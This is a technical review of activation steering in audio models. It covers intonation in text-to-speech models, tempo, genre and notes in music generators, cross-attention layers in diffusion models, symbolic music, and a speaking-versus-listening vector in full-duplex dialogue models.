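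In Phi-4-Multimodal, the correction, which uses a vector computed without any audio, reduced this rate for Russian speech from 91.4% to 62.2%. It didn't help with Arabic, which the model does not support. In Qwen2-Audio, it reduced the rate for Arabic from 45.9% to 40.5% but barely changed it for Russian. The random-vector control tested the transcription vector but not this one, though the 29-point drop for Russian in Phi-4-Multimodal is unlikely to be due to chance.

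*SALSA* (2026) argues that contrastive vectors are poorly suited to speech tasks because matched recordings are scarce and acoustic variation obscures the contrast, so it trains its vectors instead. Baroudi and colleagues avoid both problems by pairing the same clip with different instructions. This works only when an instruction can elicit the desired property, so it wouldn't yield a vector for a voice the model can't produce on request.

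A vector described as "text-derived" can still be computed from inputs that include speech. *SARSteer* (2025) uses the term for a vector that makes audio-language models refuse harmful spoken requests. The vector is the difference between the model's activations for a spoken request followed by a written refusal and its activations for the same request without the refusal, so both inputs contain speech.

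All of these experiments score written output, such as answers, transcripts and refusals, so they provide no evidence about sound quality. Even with Qwen2.5-Omni, which can speak, Ieong and colleagues scored only whether its answers were correct. The results are evidence that speech and text share some internal directions, mainly ones that determine what the model does with its input.

### A question mark and a rising voice

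In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, the output is speech and the contrasting texts differ only in one punctuation mark. Vigneaux and Cole studied the melody at the end of an English sentence, which distinguishes "It's Marilyn." from "It's Marilyn?". Linguists call this melody the nuclear tune and describe it as a sequence of high and low pitch targets.

The two open models in the study, CSM and Fish Audio S2, have the same two-part design as Moshi. A large transformer, the backbone, picks each frame's first token, and a small depth model generates the rest (31 tokens in CSM and 9 in S2).

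Prompting gave little control over the tune. Eighteen style tags for S2, including "questioning" and "very uncertain", had no clear effect on the pitch movement. Only a final question mark reliably produced a rise.

To find out where intonation is determined, Vigneaux and Cole generated 90 pairs of recordings per model, using the same voice and sentence but ending one with a full stop and the other with a question mark. They then swapped parts of the computation between the two recordings over the final word. Giving the depth model the other recording's backbone activation moved the intonation 98% of the way to the other version in CSM and 91% in S2. Giving it the other recording's first tokens instead moved the intonation 1% of the way in CSM and 11% in S2. A vector meant to change intonation therefore has to change the backbone activation.

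In CSM, the words depended on both the backbone activation and the first tokens. Combining the activation from one sentence with the first tokens from another garbled the final word, so preserving the semantic token is not enough to preserve the words in this model.

The punctuation vector is the mean backbone activation over the final word of the questions, minus the same mean for the statements. The scripts differ in only one character, but the activations are recorded while the model generates speech, so the vector may reflect the melody of that speech as well as the text. Music vectors built from contrasting text prompts have a similar ambiguity.

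The vector might also represent only the printed punctuation mark, which the depth model then converts into a melody. To test this, Vigneaux and Cole built a second vector from recordings of people imitating specified tunes, paired with unpunctuated transcripts. They subtracted the models' mean activation for a falling tune from the mean for a rising one. The same speakers said the same sentences in both groups.

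The cosine between the punctuation vector and the vector computed from the tune labels was 0.66 in CSM and 0.44 in S2. The tune labels were then shuffled 200 times, and the tune vector was recomputed each time. In 95% of the shuffles, its cosine with the punctuation vector was below 0.31 in CSM and below 0.19 in S2. A question mark in the script and a rising human voice evidently shift the backbone activation in partly the same direction.

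The overlap is far from complete. The shared direction accounts for about 44% of a vector's squared length at a cosine of 0.66, and only 19% at a cosine of 0.44. Some of the mismatch arises because the human tunes also differ in pitch on the stressed syllable, whereas the models' punctuated sentences differ only at the end. A vector for the end of the tune alone matched the punctuation vector more closely, with cosines of 0.78 and 0.80.

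Cosines are also a poor guide to what a vector will do, so whether it transfers has to be tested by steering with it. In CSM, the direction of a probe trained to tell questions from statements had a cosine of 0.64 to 0.68 with the punctuation vector, yet steering with it moved the melody only 5% of the way at its best strength. Conversely, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.25 between emotion vectors from text and from images in Qwen3-VL, but the text vectors worked nearly as well as the image vectors when added at image positions.

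### The intended tune and the tune that came out

Vigneaux and Cole first tried the punctuation vector on finished recordings, recomputing only the depth model's tokens for the final word. They measured steering strength in gaps, where one gap is the distance between the two means that define the vector. At a strength of four gaps, the melody moved about three quarters of the way in both models.

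Steering a question towards a statement damaged the voice, though. The harmonics-to-noise ratio, which falls as a voice becomes hoarse or breathy, was 15.3 dB for CSM's own statements but less than 10 dB for questions steered to the same final pitch.

They then used the vector from human recordings during generation, so the model could adjust its later tokens and timing. The resulting speech scored better on the automatic measures. But both the vector and the procedure had changed, so the improvement may not be due to the human recordings.

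The table gives the results at the steering strength that best matched the acoustics of the model's own questions or statements. A recording has "flipped" if the pitch movement on its final word crosses the boundary that best separates the model's unsteered questions from its unsteered statements. Some recordings cross it only because generation is partly random, and the fifth column shows how often.

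| Model | Push towards | Strength | Flipped | Flipped without steering | Nearest to the intended tune | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSM | a rise | 2.5 gaps | 56% | 20% | 11% | high plateau (57%) |
| S2 | a rise | 2.5 gaps | 72% | 15% | 1% | high plateau (87%) |
| CSM | a fall | 1.5 gaps | 56% | 7% | 2% | mixed ending (45%) |
| S2 | a fall | 1.5 gaps | 57% | 3% | 0% | mixed ending (47%) |

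The intended rise starts at a low pitch on the stressed syllable and climbs to the end, while the intended fall starts high and drops. The steered recordings rarely followed either pattern. Most of the sentences pushed towards a rise stayed high throughout the final word, and many of those pushed towards a fall ended neither clearly rising nor clearly falling. Changing the steering strength didn't help, since the intended rise never occurred more than 17% of the time and the intended fall never more than 2%.

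Steering did somewhat better when measured against the models' normal behaviour. Without steering, a question mark produced the intended rise in 41% of CSM's questions and 58% of S2's, and a high plateau in about a third. The models' statements were mostly low and flat, with few real falls. The vector therefore moved the end of a sentence up or down fairly reliably, but it did not select a particular tune.

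The size of the push may be part of the reason. CSM's own questions and statements lie only about 0.7 gaps apart along the steering direction, so a push of 2.5 gaps is more than three times the natural difference. That could move the pitch past that of an ordinary question and onto the plateau.

When Vigneaux and Cole computed the vector from nine speakers and steered the tenth, flip rates were still between 58% and 76%. On a scale from 1 to 5, predicted naturalness stayed within 0.2 points of the model's own questions or statements, and speaker similarity hardly changed. Steering more strongly towards falling intonation flipped about 80% of recordings, but their harmonics-to-noise ratio was 4 to 5 dB below normal. The study had no listening test, and all its material came from three short sentences.

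A pilot in CSM tried to steer statements toward a fall-rise, an intonation that no punctuation mark produces. The vector contrasted human fall-rises with low, flat tunes. At a steering strength of 2.5 gaps, 26% of 43 statements came out closest to a fall-rise, compared with none before steering. Stronger steering lost the fall-rise again. The result is weak, but prompting could not produce a fall-rise at all.

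When steering began at the final word and continued for the rest of generation, the model often failed to stop. Limiting steering to the original length of that word kept the recordings within about two frames of their original length.

The accent vector caused a similar problem at high strength, and Qwen2-Audio often kept writing past the end of a clip when given the transcription vector without an instruction. This may be because a vector averaged over the middle of a task contains no information about finishing it, and adding it at every step may hide the signal to stop.

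### An experiment that would show full transfer

The same experiment already exists for images. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that generate text and images with the same layers. For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, they computed one vector from 100 pairs of short texts and another from 100 pairs of edited images. They tried each vector on both kinds of output, and a language model judged whether the concept had become stronger. They then divided the effect of the transferred vector by the effect of the native one:

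recovery = (effect of the text vector on images) / (effect of the image vector on images)

In UniAR, the model with the best transfer, the text vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images, and the image vectors recovered 74% on text. Both figures are averages over the eight concepts, measured with steering applied to the middle layers.

Transfer was not always equal in both directions. Averaged over the models and layers tested, the vector for object size had a recovery of 1.12 from text to images but 0.32 from images to text. A recovery above 1 can also mean that the native vector was poor. In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors had average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20 on images, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mostly to weak image vectors.

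For speech, the corresponding experiment would go as follows.

1. Choose a model that processes text and speech in the same layers. Compute one emotion vector from written sentences, with no audio anywhere in the input, and another from emotional recordings.
2. Fix the script. Otherwise a sadness vector might only make the model write sad sentences, which it then reads in a sad voice.
3. Add each vector while the model speaks, over a range of strengths. Do the same with a random vector and with a text vector for a different emotion.
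4. Score the sound with an emotion classifier and human listeners, and also measure WER, speaker similarity and naturalness. Calculate the recovery.

Moshi is a suitable model for testing this. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* computes emotion vectors from recordings and adds them at layers before Moshi splits into text and audio outputs. A test could add a vector computed from text at the same layers, with the text stream fixed to a script as in that study.

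Another option is a model with a separate speech module, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, in which a language model called Thinker generates the text of the answer and a second network called Talker turns it into speech. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), Talker receives Thinker's internal representations as well as the text, and uses them to adjust loudness, emotion and melody. Adding a vector to Thinker's activations could therefore change the voice even if the words stay the same.

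In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) amplified small sets of neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio while the models repeated sentences in a different emotion. The most effective neurons were in the middle and late layers of the language model, and similar changes in the speech module had almost no effect. Listeners preferred the altered speech in 62% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues identified the neurons from successful spoken conversions, so this still isn't transfer from text, but it locates emotion control in the part of the model that also processes text. Features that are active on both text and audio could also be worth testing as steering targets.

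Zhao and colleagues computed WER from the text that the models write alongside their speech, without transcribing the audio, so the WER would not change if the voice became garbled while the text stayed correct. A transfer experiment would have to transcribe the audio, because a vector computed from text could plausibly garble the speech without affecting the written text.

A text vector has already improved Qwen2.5-Omni's written answers, and steering inside its language model has changed its voice. The same model could therefore be used to test whether a text vector for sadness affects speech. If the vector makes the voice sadder when the script is fixed, text and speech share a direction for delivery. If it changes only the wording, and only when the model can choose its own words, they share meaning but not delivery, and controlling the voice will still require recordings.

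## Does steering work on music and other audio?

Steering works on music, most clearly for simple attributes. A vector can make a piece faster, darker in tone or higher in pitch, or bring out a chosen note. Steering has much less effect on chords, scales and time signatures.

Music has no script, so word error rate can't show whether steering has damaged the output. Many music studies instead use a Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of the embeddings of two large sets of clips. The distance grows as the steered music becomes less like the reference music, but successful steering also raises it. For example, music steered to be slow differs from a mixed reference set even when it sounds good. The other common metric is the CLAP score, which measures how well the music matches a written description.

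### Tempo and timbre in MusicGen

MusicGen, an open text-to-music model from Meta, is an autoregressive transformer that predicts codec tokens. In *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025) steered it with differences in mean activations. They had a language model write four sets of 100 prompts, for fast, slow, bright and dark music. Many prompts have a counterpart with the same instrument or genre, so those features should cancel when the means are subtracted. The tempo vector probably still contains some mood, though. For example, one slow prompt asks for a calm guitar tune with a soothing feel, and its fast counterpart asks for an energetic one with an uplifting feel.

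Facchiano and colleagues recorded the activation at the end marker of each prompt. The version of MusicGen they used places the prompt directly before the music in the same sequence, so the vector comes from a text position and changes the sound at music positions. Nobody has yet shown this kind of transfer for speech. Music is an easier case because these prompts describe the sound itself and MusicGen was trained to follow such descriptions. They didn't compute a matching vector from recordings, so there is nothing to compare the text vector with.

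To test each layer, the researchers added that layer's vector while MusicGen generated music for 50 neutral prompts. This is simpler than what "activation patching" usually means, which is copying activations from one run of a model into another. They measured tempo with a beat tracker and brightness with the spectral centroid, the average frequency of the sound weighted by energy. Layers 10 to 18 produced the largest and most consistent changes, and their vectors point in similar directions. Adding one vector from this block at every layer worked better than using each layer's own vector.

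The table shows the results on 50 new prompts at a strength of 1.25, where 1 is the full gap between the two means.

| Push towards | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | beats per minute | 134.5 | 85.9 | 6.76 |
| fast | beats per minute | 134.5 | 176.0 | 4.64 |
| bright | spectral centroid (Hz) | 1,799 | 2,161 | 1.78 |
| dark | spectral centroid (Hz) | 1,799 | 1,077 | 3.49 |

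Tempo and brightness changed smoothly up to a steering strength of about 1.5. Beyond that, the Fréchet distance rose sharply and the music could drift from the target. Ten prompts were enough to shift timbre clearly, and using more than 25 added little.

Facchiano and colleagues report no random-vector control, no listening test and no comparison with asking the model for slow music. The table contains a partial control, because the fast and slow vectors are exact opposites and moved the tempo in opposite directions. Vectors that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to do that.

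### Directions from probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights also form a direction, along which the probe's score rises fastest. This direction can differ from the difference in means because training can give little weight to numbers that vary a lot within both groups. Steering along a probe's direction hardly changed the intonation in the speech model CSM, but probe directions have worked better in MusicGen.

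Koo, Wichern and colleagues (*SMITIN*, 2024) trained a probe on the output of every attention head, one of several parallel units inside a layer's attention component, using clips that either had or lacked a trait such as drums. During generation, they pushed the heads' outputs along the probes' directions. They monitored the probes as the music developed and adjusted the strength, because pushing more than necessary might have made the music incoherent over time. Most later methods fix the strength in advance.

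Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025), in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, applied probes to genre, using 900 ten-second clips each of rock, classical, electronic and jazz. They steered the residual stream of the smallest MusicGen model before the layer that represented genre best:

h′ = (h + αr) / (1 + α)

Here r is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and α lies between 0.3 and 1. The division turns the sum into a weighted average of h and r. At α = 1, the result is half the original activation plus half the genre direction.

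The effect of this step depends on the length of h. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1. If h is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, the result is (0.7, 0.7), which lies halfway between the two directions and has length of about 0.99. If h is (4, 3), which has the same direction but length 5, the result is (2.3, 1.9), so the activation turns by less than three degrees and loses 40% of its length. Joe and colleagues describe the step as normalising to unit length, which is roughly right only if h already has length 1. For a long activation, the division mostly shrinks the earlier layers' contribution, which gives the later layers more influence.

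Their strengths are not comparable with those in the tempo study for another reason. MusicGen uses classifier-free guidance, which means that it computes every step once with the prompt (c) and once without it (u), then exaggerates the difference:

output = u + s(c − u)

If a push shifts both c and u by d, the output also shifts by d. If it shifts only c, the output shifts by s × d, or 3d when s = 3. Facchiano and colleagues pushed both computations, and Joe and colleagues pushed only the one with the prompt.

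Steering raised the CLAP match with the target genre by 0.21 for classical to electronic, 0.15 for jazz to rock and 0.11 for rock to classical. A text prompt raised it by 0.13, 0.05 and 0.10. For electronic to jazz, the match fell by 0.04 with steering and by 0.09 with a prompt. CLAP scores are probably unreliable for that pair, because the electronic clips scored 0.34 for jazz before any steering, higher than the steered clips scored for their target genre in the other three transitions.

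Twenty-four listeners heard steered and prompted clips side by side and chose the better blend of the two genres. They preferred the steered clip in 60% to 81% of trials, depending on the transition and on whether they had musical training, and this includes the transition to jazz. But the prompts printed in the paper describe only the target genre, while listeners were judging the mixture. A prompted clip that turned completely into jazz would have lost, even if it followed its prompt exactly.

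### Notes, chords and schedules

*Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) applies steering to music theory rather than broad traits. Its method, MusicRFM, finds directions in the largest MusicGen model for single notes, chord types, scales and other attributes, using synthetic clips that each demonstrate one labelled property.

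1. Run each clip through the model and average its activations over time.
2. Train a predictor for the attribute, such as the presence of the note C.
3. For each clip, compute the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest.
4. Multiply each g by its own transpose and average the results into a matrix, M = mean(ggᵀ). The top eigenvector of M is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive.
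5. Stretch the activations along the sensitive directions and repeat, for 15 rounds.

The matrix keeps information that averaging the gradients would lose. Suppose the gradient g is (3, 4) for one clip and (−3, −4) for another. Their average is zero, so the direction is lost, but ggᵀ is the same matrix for both, and its top eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8). An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so a separate check must determine which way along it increases the attribute.

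During generation, MusicRFM adds the direction q at each layer and time step:

h′ = h + (η₀ × layer weight × schedule × gate) q

The base strength η₀ multiplies a vector of length 1. The layer weight is close to 1 where the probe was accurate and falls towards 0 where it was not. The schedule can change the strength over time. The gate randomly applies the push on 30% of the steps.

The table gives the results at η₀ = 0.60, the strongest setting in the main test. The percentages show how often a probe identified the intended class in the output. The last column is the CLAP match with the original prompt, which was 0.332 without steering.

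| Attribute | Chance | Prompt only | Steering only | Both | Prompt match, steering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8.3% | 43.6% | 82.4% | 95.2% | 0.303 |
| Chord types | 25.0% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 34.7% | 0.326 |
| Intervals | 8.3% | 10.4% | 22.3% | 24.5% | 0.307 |
| Scales | 14.3% | 19.0% | 17.6% | 23.0% | 0.324 |
| Chord progressions | 5.3% | 6.5% | 11.4% | 12.9% | 0.297 |
| Time signatures | 12.5% | 13.9% | 24.5% | 26.7% | 0.264 |

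Steering controls notes well, and the output still follows the prompt almost as closely. For everything else, the output is still wrong most of the time. The abstract reports that accuracy for notes rises from 0.23 to 0.82, but 0.23 is the accuracy with the weakest steering, not the accuracy without steering.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak results for scales, progressions and time signatures to averaging the activations over time, which discards the order of events. A scale depends on that order, whereas a single note such as C is the same at any moment. Probes could still recognise all these attributes in the synthetic clips from the averaged activations with at least 90% accuracy, so the averages retain the information, but steering constantly along one direction doesn't seem to reproduce the sequence.

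The scoring probes learned from the same synthetic clips as the steering directions, so they could share the same blind spots. Three measurements taken directly from the sound avoid this problem. The target note was the loudest of the twelve pitch classes in 18.5% of clips at the weakest steering strength and 66.5% at the strongest, compared with 36.0% for a prompt. The target chord type was the most frequent one in 35.0% of clips at the strongest setting, compared with 26.4%. For tempo, the rate of note onsets was 18.7 per second when the model was steered towards slow music and 31.7 when it was steered towards fast music, while prompts gave 25.0 and 30.6. Steering therefore slowed the music further than a prompt did, but sped it up only slightly more. The researchers counted onsets because ordinary tempo detectors had missed audible differences between their fast and slow clips, so the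 beat-tracker results above should also be treated with some caution.

Without the gate and the layer weights, steering did far more damage to the prompt match. Adding the note directions at all 48 layers on every step gave an accuracy of 96.4% but a prompt match of only 0.155. Steering on a random 30% of the steps gave an accuracy of 69.7% and a prompt match of 0.306, while steering on every step but only at the eight best layers gave 67.8% and 0.291. Both restrictions also reduce the total amount of steering, and the study didn't test constant steering at 30% of the strength, so the gate may be no better than lowering the strength.

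The schedules allow a note to fade in or out, and the probe's confidence in the note closely followed the shape of each schedule. In one test, the push faded from one note to another over 1,500 steps, and the output moved from the first note to the second as intended. Timing also affected how much the push reduced the prompt match. The match was 0.227 when the push rose steadily over 1,500 steps and 0.257 when it fell steadily, although the total push was the same.

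Steering along two directions at once did more damage. Steering notes at η₀ = 0.60 alongside a second attribute gave a note accuracy of 92.0%, but the prompt match fell to 0.133. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the higher accuracy is partly a side effect of the damage, because a probe can recognise the target class more easily if the clips lose their variety.

Twelve listeners rated clips with a single score that combined sound quality and control. Note clips averaged 57 without steering, 68 with the uniform push and 73 with the weights and the gate. Tempo clips averaged 56 without steering and 73 with either method. Steering clearly helped, but we can't tell from the combined score how much loss of sound quality the listeners accepted in exchange for control.

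### Where diffusion models read the prompt

Diffusion and flow-matching models for music usually take in the prompt through cross-attention, a component in each layer that lets every frame of audio use information from the text. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to test which of these components determine the musical content.

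They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as a female or a male voice. They generated music from the first prompt and saved what each cross-attention component had computed from the words. Then they generated music from the second prompt, but replaced those values at a single layer with the saved ones. The impact of a layer is the share of the full change that this one replacement brings about:

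impact = (match with one layer replaced − match with none) / (match with all layers replaced − match with none)

For example, music from the male-voice prompt might match "female voice" at 0.2, and music from the female-voice prompt might match it at 0.4. If replacing one layer gives a match of 0.3, that layer has an impact of 0.5.

The test covered vocal gender, tempo, mood, six instruments and three genres, with up to 2,048 clips per concept. In all three models, a few neighbouring layers accounted for most of the effect on all of these concepts.

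| Model | Type | Layers with an average impact of at least 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | diffusion (U-Net) | 45–51 of 64 |
| Stable Audio Open | diffusion (transformer) | 12–14 of 24 |
| Ace-Step | flow matching (transformer) | 7 and 8 of 24 |

The experiment replaces only the information the model takes from the prompt. It shows which layers bring that information into the music, but the model could then represent tempo or mood in other layers, which the experiment did not test.

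Staniszewski and colleagues computed steering vectors as differences in means from the cross-attention outputs, with a separate vector for each refinement step. They compared steering all layers, only the layers in the table, and only the other layers. Steering the other layers had almost no effect on the concept, even though they made up 22 of the 24 layers in Ace-Step. For female vocals, it moved the music in the wrong direction. This is good evidence that the location matters. It is also a partial control, since applying the same method to many layers did not produce the intended effect.

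Steering a few layers and steering all layers gave closer results. Any steering changes the original piece, so Staniszewski and colleagues plotted the gain in the target concept against how much of the original survived, and measured the area under the curve. In Ace-Step, steering only layers 7 and 8 instead of all layers raised the average area over nine concepts from 0.075 to 0.104 with one scoring model and from 0.046 to 0.065 with CLAP. Both gains are about 40%, but the first pair of values has uncertainties of 0.016 and 0.019, so the difference between them is only a little larger than its standard error. Vectors built from sparse autoencoder features at the same layers scored slightly higher, at 0.118 and 0.070.

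A listening test with 32 people supports this result. They rated clips in which the models added piano or female vocals or changed the tempo. When judging whether the change was both present and seamless, they preferred steering at the few layers in 47% of comparisons and steering at all layers in 15%. The rest were ties. They noticed smaller differences between the two methods in sound quality.

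Activation steering at the few layers also did better than changing the prompt partway through generation, which scored 0.084 and 0.049. A method that trains small weight changes for each concept came close, at 0.086 and 0.067, and was almost level on CLAP. Limiting the trained changes to the same few layers made the results 21% and 25% worse. These layers therefore seem well suited to using what the model already computes, but not to training it to do something new.

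Summing difference-in-means vectors to combine concepts also worked better at the selected layers than at every layer. This was true for all nine combinations of two or three concepts. For example, combining piano and violin scored 0.094 at the selected layers and 0.048 at every layer.

*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* reports that vectors from linear probes for instruments, vocals and genre had the strongest effect at early layers of Stable Audio Open, whereas patching pointed to the middle layers. The two results can both be true because patching shows where the prompt has its influence, while a vector added early stays in the residual stream and passes through all the later layers. The probing study measured its effects mainly with probes, which may respond to changes that listeners cannot hear. In checks with a separate audio-language model, steering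 could suppress a concept, but adding one worked only in some settings. Overly strong steering could also degrade the music.

*Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) trains a small network, or probe, to recognise pitch classes in the compressed sound representation that Stable Audio Open refines. During generation, the method uses the probe's gradient to move the representation towards the wanted pitches. Unlike a fixed vector derived from a probe, which stays the same whether or not the right note is already there, this correction depends on the current state of the clip.

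### One researcher's mood vector

Stability AI released Stable Audio 3 in May 2026. Soon after, Camporese tested a difference-in-means steering vector on its 24-layer transformer in *Mood Vectors in Audio Diffusion*, a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. He wrote 50 pairs of prompts across ten genres, for example pairing a cheerful guitar piece in a major key with a lonely one in a minor key.

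Probes separated happy from sad activations best at layer 11, with 88.3% accuracy. The next four best layers scored between 83.3% and 86.7%. The size of the test is unclear, because these figures are all multiples of one sixtieth, while 50 pairs would give 100 activations. If the test used 60 activations, layer 11 would be only three examples ahead of the fifth-best layer. The result supports a broad region in the first half of the network more than it supports layer 11 in particular.

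He then steered the five best layers together, with vectors of length 1 and strengths from −20 to 20. Each clip's score was its CLAP match with "happy music" minus its match with "sad music". The average rank correlation between strength and score was 0.713, where 1 would mean every increase in strength raised the score. The correlation was 0.950 for jazz and 0.933 for piano, but only 0.367 for lo-fi hip hop and 0.300 for techno. Each sweep used nine strengths and one random seed, so one odd clip can shift a genre's value noticeably. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes, so it can be 1 even if the mood barely changes.

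The mood vector also changed energy. Negative strengths gave slower, sparser music, and positive ones gave busier arrangements. Happy music tends to be more energetic in the training data, so a comparison of happy and sad prompts will capture differences in both mood and energy. Camporese proposes separate vectors for mood and energy, each from pairs that differ in only one of them, such as energetic happy music and energetic sad music for mood.

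At −20, some pieces faded out as if they were ending, especially piano, strings and ambient music. Camporese suggests that the model has learned to associate endings with sadness. The fade could equally come from the energy part of the vector, since music that keeps losing energy eventually goes silent. Other large pushes might also make the music stop, but there was no comparison with a random vector of the same length.

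His first attempts had no audible effect, even at a strength of 100. The developers had compiled the model's layers for speed, so outside code attached in the usual way ran without changing the computation. Steering worked only after he replaced the layer's own function. When steering fails on a compiled model, the cause may therefore be the software rather than the model.

### When the model writes notes

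Symbolic music models produce a score instead of sound. The Multitrack Music Transformer generates a sequence of events, each with a beat, a pitch, a duration and an instrument, and a synthesiser plays them. Steering can therefore make the composition worse without affecting the audio quality, and researchers can read pitch and duration from the output without a classifier.

In *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) computed a pitch vector from 1,280 high-pitched and 1,280 low-pitched orchestral segments, and a note-length vector from segments with long and short notes. They added the vectors at every layer. Without steering, the average pitch was 65.7 on the MIDI scale, where one unit is a semitone and 60 is middle C. It rose to 81.2 at a steering strength of α = 2 and fell to 36.7 at α = −2. Average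 note length was 7.5 ticks (the model's smallest time unit) without steering, 38.1 at α = 2 and 3.1 at α = −2.

Their damage score adds up how far a piece departs from typical values for three properties: the spread of notes over the twelve pitch classes, how well the notes fit a scale, and the regularity of the rhythm. They consider music with a score of up to 3 coherent, and a score of around 10 close to random notes. Steering pitch upward scored 2.01, and steering it downward scored only 0.25. But steering downward lowered the music by 29 semitones, more than two octaves, which would make most orchestral writing sound muddy. The score doesn't measure this because none of the three properties depends on the octave.

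Prokopiou and colleagues also tested whether steering could overcome the preceding music. They started from 16 beats of very low-pitched or very high-pitched music and steered the continuation in the opposite direction. The pitch moved in the intended direction in 93.4% of cases, by an average of 31.7 semitones. Some of this shift would probably have happened without steering, because a continuation of an unusually low opening tends to drift back towards ordinary pitches. The reported results do not include unsteered continuations of the same openings.

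Their follow-up study, *Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026), shows how strong that drift can be. They steered pieces away from their opening and then tried to bring them back. The music recovered 46% to 74% of the way with active steering, and 36% to 62% when they just stopped steering.

Pitch and duration are hard to control separately because high passages in the training music often have short notes. The cosine between the pitch and duration vectors averaged 0.49 in absolute value across the layers and reached 0.81 at layer 3. The earlier study therefore removed the part of the duration vector that lies along the pitch vector, which leaves the two perpendicular. EmoSteer-TTS uses the same projection, with β = 1, to remove an emotion. Both attributes then moved as intended in 88.5% of pieces, compared with 85.2% when the vectors were simply added, and the damage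 score fell from 2.31 to 2.14. Because the vectors overlap so much, these small gains suggest that interference between them was not the main problem.

*Closing the Loop* also replaces the fixed steering strength with feedback. At each step, a controller measures how active the target features are. It increases the strength if they stay below a goal and reduces it once they respond. For higher pitch, the controller reached the same result with an average strength of 1.15 as a fixed strength of 3.0 did. The Fréchet distance from real music was 381.5 without steering, 487.7 with the fixed strength and 461.9 with feedback, so feedback removed about a quarter of the distance that the fixed strength added. Feedback did worse for longer notes, with a damage score of 8.45 compared with 2.84 for the fixed strength, even though the notes came out shorter.

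The compositions deteriorate even though no codec or sound-generating stage is involved. The way audio models turn tokens into sound therefore can't be the only cause of the damage from strong steering.

### Other sounds

No published experiment appears to steer activations to change environmental sounds, such as rain, traffic or footsteps. The closest method is FreeSliders, which Staniszewski and colleagues describe and test on music. Its developers used it to control acoustic concepts in Stable Audio, but it changes the model's noise prediction at the end of each refinement step, not its internal activations.

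The missing experiment on sound effects could use existing models, since AudioLDM2 and Stable Audio Open can both generate them. The prompts could contrast light and heavy rain, or near and distant traffic. Scoring would be harder than for music, because steering towards heavier rain could simply add noise, and a classifier might well accept that as rain.

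## What does a direction between speech and silence do to the output?

A literature search found no experiment that adds a plain speech-minus-silence vector to a sound generator and describes the result. The closest experiment uses a vector that points from speaking towards listening. This vector helps spoken dialogue models catch the first word of an interruption, but nobody has measured whether it also makes them stop talking. Related vectors can stop speech recognisers from transcribing noise as words, and can make audio-language models rely more on their audio input. Both kinds of model output text, so these results are only indirect evidence about generated sound.

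### Speaking and listening in a full-duplex model

A full-duplex model handles the user's voice and its own speech in the same activations. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026) studied how three open models, Moshi, PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat, combine the two.

The first analysis used the logit lens, which applies a transformer's final prediction step to an earlier layer to show which tokens that layer already favours. In one test, a user asked PersonaPlex to explain the "pros and cons" of renewable energy. After the word "their", the middle layers favoured "own" and "pro", and after "pros and" they favoured "con" and "cons". PersonaPlex was silent at the time, so these were predictions of the user's words. When it was speaking, the middle layers followed its own output instead.

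Chang and colleagues turn this observation into two scores for each frame. Generation affinity is the probability an activation gives to the model's own output in that frame, averaged over one text token and one audio token. Perception affinity is the probability it gives to the user's next audio token. They call a frame with high generation affinity generative and one with high perception affinity perceptive.

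When the user and PersonaPlex take turns, perception affinity rises almost as soon as the user starts to speak. When the user interrupts PersonaPlex mid-answer, perception affinity stays low for seven or eight frames, or about 0.6 seconds. Generation affinity takes about 20 frames to fall, compared with about five without an interruption. Chang and colleagues call this delay state inertia. The user can finish a short first word before the delay ends.

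### The perception vector

Chang and colleagues compute the perception vector from 100 recordings in which a synthetic voice speaks for 15 to 20 seconds and then leaves ten seconds for the model to reply. They average each frame's generation affinity and perception affinity separately over layers 12 to 24, then sort the frames using a threshold for each score. For PersonaPlex and Moshi, the thresholds are about 3% for generation affinity and 2% for perception affinity. A frame counts as perceptive if it reaches only the perception threshold, and as generative if it reaches only the generation threshold. They discard frames that reach both or neither. The vector is the mean activation of the perceptive frames minus the mean activation of the generative ones.

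This sorting depends on what an activation predicts, and a model can be in the perceptive or generative state whether or not it is making a sound. But the two voices take turns in these recordings, so the model is probably silent in most perceptive frames and talking in most generative ones. The vector therefore likely contains some of the difference between the model being silent and speaking, mixed with the difference between hearing the user and hearing nothing. Frames in which the user and the model are both quiet, or both talking, would help separate these two differences.

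During a conversation, a detector that responds to loudness marks the moment when the user cuts in. The code then steers one layer for three frames, with a strength that falls in a straight line:

h′ = h + α(1 − k/3)v, for k = 0, 1 and 2

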